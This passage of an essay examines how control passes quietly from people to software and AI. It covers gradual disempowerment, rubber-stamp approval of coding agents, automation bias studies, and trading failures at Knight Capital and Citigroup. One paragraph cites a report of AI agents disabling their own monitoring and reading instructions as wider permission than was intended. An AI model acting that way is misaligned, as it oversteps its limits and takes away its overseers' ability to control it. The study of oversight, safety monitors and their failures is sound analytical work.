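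The chance that someone refuses an instruction also rises with the number of people needed to carry it out. If an instruction needs 20 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them comply is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If automation cuts the number of people needed to two, the chance is about 90%, and if it cuts the number to zero, nobody can refuse. Real refusals aren't independent, because one brave person can encourage the rest and one dismissal can silence them. The same arithmetic applies to good instructions, so a stubborn workforce can also block a reform that everyone else needs. But a firm that automates those jobs removes this check on its orders, usually without having considered whether it wanted to.

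AI models refuse some requests too, but their developers largely determine when. Copies of one model also tend to refuse the same things, so a thousand copies offer much less protection than a thousand workers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company wants its models to follow a chain of command made up of its published rules and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, rather than pursue its goal of benefiting humanity independently. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality for an enormous number of people. That seems a good reason for restraint, but it also means that such a model isn't meant to replace the independent consciences of the people whose work it does.

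### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this argument from firms to whole societies. People influence their economies, cultures and governments partly deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they can't run without them. A government needs people to staff its offices and pay its taxes, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, even if its leaders don't care about them.

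As AI replaces human labour and thought, governments need their citizens less and have less reason to serve them. People's losses of economic, cultural and political influence may then reinforce one another, since economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn shape the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose influence even if no AI tries to seize power. On this account, governments stop needing their citizens because employers each decide to save on wages, without anyone choosing that outcome.

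The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts part of this but disputes where the power goes. It argues that people who lose their wages would still own things, so the income from automated work would go to human owners of capital, and governments could tax and redistribute it. The leaders of a few large countries and AI companies would keep their positions. If their AI systems were truthful, these leaders would hear about the danger in time, and there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement. The essay therefore considers extreme concentration of power in a small group more likely. Its author guesses that the disempowerment of everybody, with AI that reliably does what people want, is about ten times less likely than either that concentration or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

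The essay also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since a well-designed system might decide more wisely than selfish and incompetent humans. Krook (2025) disagrees in *When Autonomy Breaks*. He imagines an AI that always acts in humanity's best interests and compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult whom a court considers unable to make them. He thinks no benefit can make up for losing the ability to run one's own life. Better evidence about AI won't settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

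In the discussion below the essay, one of the paper's authors replied that formal power can stop being real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the name of His Majesty. Centuries ago the monarch had a lot of say over taxes and could spend the money, but now has almost no say. The same could happen to people who own capital on paper, especially since their property is only as safe as the state that protects it. The author also questioned whether a few dozen people really control a state or a large corporation, because the person at the top often serves the institution more than they control it. AI systems loyal to the institution might then leave its human leaders to rubber-stamp whatever the systems propose.

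Another commenter pointed out that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their powers without a fight, with those examples in mind. This seems right, and it makes the monarchy a poor example of a silent transfer. The reply's main point still holds, since Aghion and Tirole's busy boss loses real authority without any revolution. But that boss can regain it by finding time to check, and the paper's argument depends on a loss that people can't reverse.

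Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. Their account includes plenty of feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. But new technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did.

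How much this helps depends on when people resist. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers' labour. Studios still needed writers in 2023, but people whose jobs have already been automated have no labour to withhold. They can still vote, boycott and riot, although Kulveit and colleagues, as Jedlička reads them, expect a security apparatus strengthened by AI to hold off a revolution. Jedlička's objection is therefore strong for the early stages of their scenario but weak for the last ones, and people who want to use this check would be wise to do so early.

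### Whether managers took the decisions first

All of this assumes that workers still have decisions to lose. In *Can machines replace human workers?*, a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Fernandez Macias (2026) argues that they mostly don't by the time a machine can do their job. Fernandez Macias divides labour into an operational component, which is carrying out steps that someone can specify, and an agentic component, which is interpreting situations, using judgement and adapting. Machines can replace only the operational component, so a firm can automate a job only after it has reorganised the work to remove the judgement.

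The main historical example is Taylorism. In the early twentieth century, followers of the American engineer Frederick Taylor broke jobs into small timed movements, chose one correct way to do each, and gave the planning to managers. Workers lost their discretion first, and machines came afterwards. Numerically controlled machine tools, for example, followed instructions that someone had already written. Pasquinelli (2024), in *Theories of Automation*, describes a family of labour theories that explain automation by the way people had already divided up the work. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) is probably the most influential of these. The pattern may well be continuing, since *Data, algorithms and platforms* (2026), a companion paper by Fernandez Macias, reports that digitisation has considerably eroded workers' autonomy.

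The argument is powerful when applied to the paint chain. Suppose head office spent ten years writing a manual. Clerks must order at 40 units, must not telephone suppliers and must never hold an order back, and anyone who uses their own judgement gets a warning. When the software arrives, it does what the clerks were already doing. The 400 tins of white gloss would have turned up anyway, because the clerk was not allowed to question the figure. The decisions had moved from the clerks to head office years before the software arrived, and everybody in the shop knew it.

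Work-to-rule disputes are a problem for this argument. Caterpillar's engineers had specified the procedures, but the workers had replaced them with better ones. A job can require far more judgement than its manual suggests. Managers who believe the manual will automate the job too soon, and the remaining decisions will go to the software. Fernandez Macias could answer that such a firm hasn't replaced the worker, because it has lost part of what the worker produced. That is true of the house in two colours, but the firm has still dismissed the worker, and the software now settles without judgement the cases that used to need it.

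AI agents with broad goals are a harder test, because they can take on work that no planning office has first broken into steps. Carrigan, in *The declining potential for agency with LLMs*, quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick on a map that an AI made. The AI made "hundreds of little choices" that Mollick did not understand and had no chance to weigh in on. Mollick also found the result in many ways miraculous, so it is hard to argue that the work lost its value when the AI took over the judgement.

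Fernandez Macias replies that an AI's agency is only simulated, since a system with real agency could refuse and resist as workers can. *Agents without Agency*, by Timaite and Castelle, similarly disputes the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. They may be right, but effective autonomy doesn't depend on real agency, and the AI still settled the details of the map. The distinction does matter for refusal, because a firm that replaces its staff with such agents could get most of the staff's judgement with little of their resistance. That would be close to the dystopia Fernandez Macias considers possible, in which a few people hold agency and machines carry out the rest.

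An agent given a broad goal also has to work out the limits of its own permission. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI found agents interpreting routine instructions as wider permission than anyone had meant to give. In a paint chain, software would take over very few decisions at a branch that runs on the manual, because head office made them long ago. But if the manager of another branch tells an agent to "keep the shop stocked", hundreds of decisions could pass to it on the first day.

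## When human approval stops deciding anything

The manager of that branch could insist on approving every choice the agent makes. Many organisations start this way. At first their software only advises, and later it acts whenever a person approves. The approvals then become routine, and eventually somebody switches them off. Much of the control passes to the software while the approvals are becoming routine, when a person is still recorded as making every decision.

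### From approving everything to approving nothing

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has gone through the later stages of this process. It writes and runs programs on a user's computer, and by default it asked for approval before every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that users approved 97% of these requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks off.

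In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several of its subscription plans. An automated check now reviews each action and blocks those it classes as dangerous, so people see far fewer approval requests. Cursor, which makes a competing tool, has also made an automated reviewer the default for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give much the same reason as Anthropic, that people stop reading requests carefully after seeing enough of them.

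A high approval rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of commands. Claude Code's users were also willing to say no, since they rejected 39% of the plans it submitted for approval.

Switching off the approvals was the most open step. Anthropic announced it a week ahead, and users can switch them back on. If users had already stopped reading the requests, control had passed to the AI months earlier.

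### Why people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following bad advice, as when a supervisor approves 400 tins of white gloss despite knowing that the shop sells four a day. An error of omission is missing a problem because the software didn't flag it. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which an automated aid sometimes failed to give a warning. People with the aid missed 41% of the problems, compared with 3% for people without it.

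Complacency means checking less because the system has worked well. A complacent supervisor never opens the stock figures, whereas a biased one opens them, sees that they look wrong and trusts the software anyway. Complacency can be reasonable, since Aghion and Tirole's model implies that checking good software may not be worth the effort. Relying on software also helps when the software is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made a correct decision about ten times as likely, while wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were without help.

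Disagreeing also takes more work than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort.

In the paint chain, suppose approving a draft order takes five seconds and correcting one takes ten minutes. Approving 900 drafts takes 75 minutes, which leaves time in an eight-hour day for about 40 corrections. If 90 drafts are wrong, at least 50 of them will go out uncorrected, even if the supervisor spots every mistake at a glance.

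Adding an explanation to each draft might not help. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can make people rely on AI more, but that they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In the best-known experiment on this, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, purely on the applicants' maths ability. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths, so each had a right answer. Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

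Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter a near-perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice. The results below come from the other 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI | AI's own accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
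| None | – | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| Good | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Near-perfect | over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 60% longer on each application than those with the better one, which supports the idea that better AI makes people check less. There is much less evidence that the recruiters with the weaker AI also made better decisions. The gap in accuracy was one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would appear about half the time by chance. On a ten-point scale that also counted confidence, they scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which fits the time figures better than the accuracy figures.

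Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the good AI would have scored 85% without any recruiters. The table suggests why the recruiters scored lower with it. Out of 100 applications, the AI got 15 wrong, and the recruiters reversed about 8 of those mistakes, but they also reversed about 18 of its 85 correct answers. They were attentive enough to override the AI, but most of their reversals introduced errors. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, partly because the descriptions of the two AIs differed by only a few words and numbers, but is more optimistic that the results on time and effort would.

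Recruiters can agree with an AI without deferring to it. A recruiter who ignored the good AI and was right 72% of the time would still have agreed with it on about 66% of applications, if the recruiter's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. Recruiters actually agreed with it on 74%, so the AI may have changed fairly few decisions. Even recruiters who knew their AI was almost never wrong overruled it about 15% of the time. Experienced recruiters gained less from the near-perfect AI than inexperienced ones did, probably because they trusted their own judgement more.

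### How many planted errors people catch

In a coding study, Anthropic tested more directly whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

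Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It missed 116, and the testers caught only 6 of those, so adding human approval in this test would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

The testers worked in a practice environment where none of their own files were at risk, and programmers might take more care on a real project. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that approval requests were unnecessary. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and real users could catch three times the testers' 13.6% of dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

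Experts make similar mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals, since the AI was simulated and made far more mistakes than a real product should. But an AI that is wrong this often also gives people more chances to become suspicious than one that is rarely wrong.

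*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found much less automation bias among pathologists, at about 7% in its purest form. They tended to keep their first assessment when the AI contradicted it, even if the AI was right. Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make it more severe. The pathologists may have resisted the AI's suggestions because they had formed a view before considering them. If so, it matters a great deal whether people make their own assessment before or after they see the AI's, and a firm can change that order cheaply.

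### What months of reviewing do

Laboratory sessions last about an hour, whereas *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines reviewers' behaviour over months. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, and the share of reviews that requested changes halved.

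Over roughly the same months, approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The AI submissions also stayed about the same size. Yu and colleagues conclude that habit is a better explanation than well-founded trust, because reviewers with good reason to trust the code would approve more of it but inspect it just as closely.

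That last step is doubtful, because well-founded trust is also a reason to check less. Better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the code improved. At the end, reviewers still approved fewer than half of the submissions, and 28% of reviewers had become stricter. The study shows a drift in standards that managers should watch, but these reviewers were still making decisions.

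### Reviews that changed the result

Human review can catch a system's mistakes in real work. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied an American child-protection hotline where software scored the risk to each child. A technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overriding the software required a supervisor's permission. They also had information from the caller that the score didn't take into account.

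It is harder to show that people improve on a good AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors who worked with AI made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources. But the doctors with AI didn't clearly do better than the AI alone, so the trial doesn't show that they improved on its diagnoses.

Doctors don't always copy the AI, though. In a trial in working clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found almost no difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and the notes of those who didn't.

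Software engineers at Google had more influence over the result. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) describe leaving an AI to speed up a large program for 11 hours without supervision. Human reviewers then accepted two of its improvements and rejected four, so the engineers plainly decided what went into the program. However, this is a single case from the company that sells the AI, and it doesn't prove that the rejections were right.

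### Drifting away, or supervising the exceptions?

People who stop approving each step may still be supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how Claude Code users' behaviour changed with experience, when users still had to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with about 5% for new users.

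The share of sessions in which nobody approves anything has doubled. This could mean that users are ceding authority to the software, but Anthropic thinks it more likely that experienced users now supervise the exceptions instead of every step. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, which suggests that the users who interrupted were following the work.

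The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt. When that person switches to automatic approval, interruptions should rise even if they pay less attention. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. The study counts interruptions but not how many mistakes they prevented.

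The right reading probably depends on how fast a mistake takes effect. By January 2026 the longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted more than 45 minutes. A user who checks on such a job every few minutes can see that the agent has misunderstood the task and stop it. But deleting a folder takes less than a second, so an interruption comes too late. Supervising the exceptions keeps people in control of slow work, but fast and irreversible actions need some other safeguard.

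Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000. Less reassuringly, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

Auto mode uses an automated check to review fast actions and leaves the general direction to the user. If the planted-command test is roughly right, users lose little control over single commands, because they rarely exercised it. Anthropic now sets most of the rules for what counts as dangerous, so some control has passed to a supplier as well as to software.

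### Typing can go while direction stays

A manager who dictates a letter has stopped typing but still decides what the letter says. Much of the shift to AI-written code may be similar. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and then 75%, with human developers reviewing it. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise found that AI was automating parts of AI research while people remained involved.

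So the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it decides. The 88% figure is better, but it is only evidence that a person took part in most changes, not of how many of the choices that person made. "Steer" could cover both an engineer who designs the whole change and one who types a single sentence and accepts whatever comes back.

Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google Cloud, writes that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. According to 404 Media's *Google employees internally share memes about how its AI sucks*, AI-generated code is harder to review because there is so much of it and because nobody wrote it, so nobody understands it. If the queue of code awaiting review keeps growing, reviewers will be under pressure to approve code they haven't understood.

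Some of the direction is moving to AI too. Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (November 2026) reported that agents at the lab now control part of its computing budget and decide which experiments to run, though the lab hasn't disclosed how much of the budget they control. Two days later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, considered AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent progress. The lab has been open about giving agents this budget, so the delegation looks deliberate, but October's 88% figure may already be out of date.

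### What makes an approval real

A signature can exist without the information, time, competence or freedom to refuse that a real review needs.

The person approving needs information besides the software's own proposal. Staff at the child-protection hotline had the caller's account. The paint chain's supervisor could be given each shop's sales history next to the draft order, which would make it obvious that 400 tins of white gloss is far too many. The proposal also has to be at a level a person can judge. This may partly explain why Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, since a plan shows what the agent is trying to do, which is often unclear from a single command.

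A supervisor with 900 orders and eight hours has 32 seconds for each, about as long as the recruiters with the weaker AI spent on one short application. That might be enough for the first few dozen, but the testers' performance after 50 requests suggests it won't be for the rest. Asking for fewer approvals would probably work better than asking people to concentrate harder. Time alone doesn't guarantee attention. As the reviewers Yu and colleagues studied gained experience, they commented less, even though their median time to return a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because the code was waiting in a queue.

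Competence helps, but not enough. The very experienced radiologists resisted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the beginners, yet still accepted too many. A firm also can't assume its reviewers will stay competent, because people lose skills they no longer use.

Whether a supervisor can use a reject button in practice depends on what happens after a rejection. If rejecting an order would leave the shelves empty, the supervisor will approve almost anything. The same is true if the firm judges supervisors by orders cleared per hour, or blames them for every delay but never for a bad order that the software proposed.

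A review needs all four at once. If each is present in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all four are present in only about 41%. Even then, the supervisor has to want to look, which depends on their incentives.

Suppose the order for 400 tins reaches a supervisor who knows paint, can see the sales history and is free to reject the draft. With ten minutes to spare at nine in the morning, the supervisor would probably phone the shop. But if the order comes up at ten to five, with 60 orders left, the supervisor clicks "approve" without checking it, and the log entry looks the same as one for a checked order.

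## Automated trading: when people are too slow to intervene

Even a supervisor who reads every order carefully can't control software that does damage faster than anyone can read. This has happened several times in financial markets, and regulators have published detailed accounts. Most of the software involved was far simpler than today's AI.

### How long people have

People keep control of an automated process only if they are quick enough:

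time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time to serious loss

In the paint shop, four hours passed between the order for 400 tins and the loading of the van, but the manager wasn't there to notice the order for six.

Whether a loss is serious depends on how much the firm can afford to lose. If a fault loses r pounds a minute and the firm can bear a loss of L pounds, the loss becomes serious after L/r minutes. A shop that can bear £3,000 has ten hours to deal with a fault that loses £5 a minute, but only 36 seconds if it loses £5,000 a minute.

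Replacing traders with software leaves fewer people to notice a mistake and lets the mistake spread faster. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *How Do Broker-Dealers/Futures Commission Merchants Control the Risks of High Speed* describes how trading moved from exchange floors to people clicking on screens, and then to computers that send thousands of order messages a second. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, notes that once a firm has deployed such a program, "the intervention of the human hand is not required", though it considers close monitoring desirable. A firm that follows this advice has people watching the program, but it trades far faster than they can follow.

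### Knight Capital's router

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a regulator's order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the fault to Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg sent out small orders until they added up to what the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which now had no way to stop.

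In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for an old function, Power Peg. This was safe only if Knight removed Power Peg from every server. A technician missed one of the eight servers during the update. Nobody checked the work, because Knight had no rule requiring a check.

On 1 August the seven updated servers worked properly, but on the eighth server the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others.

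Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. It won't have built up evenly, but if the firm could have absorbed a loss of $20 million, its staff had roughly two minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and act.

Knight's staff had a much earlier warning. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails concerned different orders, meant for trading before the market opened at 9:30, but the cause was the same. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them as they arrived. Eighty-nine minutes would probably have been enough to compare the eight servers, so people still had time to intervene at 8:01, but they didn't because nobody noticed the problem.

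By 9:30 the problem was easy to notice, and senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that Knight used for trades it couldn't match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so if they all went into this account, it passed its limit in under a second. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Its main risk monitor, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened and raised no alarms. It also didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

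Knight's technology team still had to diagnose the fault, and the router kept trading while they searched. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was a reasonable guess, since new code is the obvious suspect on the day it goes live, but it turned on Power Peg on those servers too. To satisfy the inequality, people must therefore act correctly as well as quickly, because a wrong fix uses up time and can speed up the loss.

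Staff could have disconnected the router without diagnosing the fault. But the SEC found that Knight had no procedures for staff to follow in such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Without that guidance, a technician would have had to decide alone to shut down a router that handled at least 1% of American share trading.

### A fault or a gain in autonomy?

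The router had no intelligence and didn't gain autonomy by malfunctioning, so it would be odd to call its 4 million trades decisions. Knight's engineers had decided that Power Peg shouldn't run and that an order should end once it was filled. The router went against those decisions rather than settling something people had left undecided, so the trades fail the first condition of the four-part test.

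The case looks different if we ask who decided when to stop. A human broker who had bought a customer's 1,000 shares would have stopped there instead of buying them again several thousand times, and stopping is an unlisted decision. Knight had written no rule for stopping the router if the counting failed, so the choice was settled by default when the router kept trading. People could presumably have shut it down, but they didn't know enough to do so until the loss was enormous.

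It is less obvious whether anyone had authorised this, because Knight's compliance department had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the law, and its chief executive had signed a certificate. But the initial review did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Like the paint shop manager who signs that the software "handles reordering", the department and the chief executive approved something without knowing what it included.

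I would therefore date the silent transfer earlier than the disaster.

The transfer of decisions took place when Knight Capital connected a very fast trading program to the market with no automatic way to stop it. From then on, any similar fault would have continued until people found it.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Two years earlier, a program had helped to cause a stock market crash even though it followed its user's instructions exactly. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points and then recovered most of the loss. Staff of two American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, investigated the crash, and MarketWatch published an edited summary of their report in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

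At 2:32 p.m., with the market already falling, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Leaving price out of the instruction gave price a weight of zero, as with the vase in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example.

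Volume was a poor guide to how many people wanted to buy. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within moments, began passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. If this kind of trading doubles the volume from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, a target of 9% of volume rises from 4,500 contracts a minute to 9,000 without any new buyers. The selling program sold faster in response to higher volume. Between 2:41 and 2:45 the price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5%.

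The same company had made a sale of at least this size within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

This comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of human judgement, because the slower sale also used better programs and the market on 6 May was already under stress. The program also wasn't the only seller. Before the price reached its lowest point, it sold about 35,000 contracts, while all the long-term sellers together sold more than 80,000 net. The program sold its other 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, as prices were rising. In *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a CFTC commissioner concluded that there was "no one culprit". *The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, found that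 high-frequency traders had behaved much as they did on the three previous days and did not cause the crash.

On the four-part test, the sale looks more like an open delegation that went badly than a silent transfer. The company had previously used programs that took account of price, and this time it chose one that didn't. It also had 13 minutes before the low point, so a trader watching the screen could probably have stopped the sale. The company may not have realised that the program would sell faster as the market panicked, and to that extent the pace of selling was left to the program without anyone having considered it. The test doesn't fit the crash as a whole well, because nobody has the right to decide the price of a share index, so there was no such right to lose to a machine.

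A five-second pause ended the fall in the E-Mini. An automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading at 2:45:28, and when trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. The pause was too short for anyone to diagnose the crash, but it gave buyers a chance to come back.

Handing control back to people worked less well in the market for individual shares. Many firms' programs paused automatically so that traders could assess the risk. Some firms then traded by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could keep up with only some of the shares. Many others withdrew. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels, but they did not cancel trades with smaller losses, such as a sale at half price.

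### A human mistake at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London made a mistake, and automatic limits did more than people to contain it. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, one of the two British regulators that fined the firm, the trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of an index, each worth about $7,700. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

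By bad luck, the screen then hid the error. It should have multiplied the 58 million units by the index price, but the price feed was unavailable, so the system used −1 instead. The screen showed −58,000,000, which was what the trader expected to see for a sale of $58 million. Other boxes showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this one.

At 8:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The trader overrode all the others, known as soft blocks, without reading the whole list, and then clicked "OK" on a second window that showed a remaining order of about $196 billion.

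| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped it before it left the order system | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected it because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended it during trading | $163 billion |
| It was still available to trade when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold it | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order by value, while the people monitoring trading stopped none of it. One team, covering for absent colleagues, received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and didn't pass them on. While the order was trading, that team was phoning other desks and checking the news to find out why European markets were falling. Another team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything.

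The trader noticed at 9:07 that the desk's risk figures were wrong, found the mistake, and after several attempts cancelled the order at 9:10:30. Noticing took 11 minutes, while diagnosing and acting took less than four. Diagnosis was easier than it was for Knight's engineers, who had to work out what a program was doing, because the trader only had to remember what they had meant to sell. A firm probably makes diagnosis slower if it removes the people who give the instructions and keeps only those who watch the alerts.

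Citigroup lost $48 million, much less than Knight, partly because the trading program spread its sales over the day, so serious losses took longer to build up. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes.

Little of this counts as software gaining autonomy, because the system carried out an instruction that a person had given and twice confirmed, though without properly checking it. A small part of the case, Citigroup's control on price moves, fits better. The control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by 5%, and staff raised this to 15% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed the figure again until after the mistake, so the trading program still had that extra freedom two years later without anyone having decided that it should.

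### Limits that work without anyone watching

A firm can usually meet the inequality better by limiting how much a program can lose before people can intervene than by making those people faster. American law already requires brokers to set limits of this kind. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires a broker to have controls designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, orders with an obviously wrong price or size, and duplicate orders. The broker must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

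Knight could have used a very simple check for duplicate orders. The SEC noted that the firm didn't compare the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Blocking anything beyond what customers had asked for would have stopped the extra trades almost at once, even if nobody knew about Power Peg.

But Knight had been under the rule for a year when it failed. Its compliance staff had mostly listed the controls it already had and confirmed that they worked. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market, and it had responded by fixing that particular system. Requiring firms to have limits therefore helps only if somebody asks what could go wrong without them.

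A limit can fail to stop a mistake if it is set at the wrong level. Citigroup had a hard block of $2 billion on each company's shares in an order but none on the order's total value, so an order covering hundreds of companies could be enormous without triggering the block. Its New York desk had had a block on the total since 2013. According to the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), such a block would have stopped the whole $444 billion order. After the mistake, Citigroup added one in London, at $4 billion, and cut the limit for each company's shares to $250 million.

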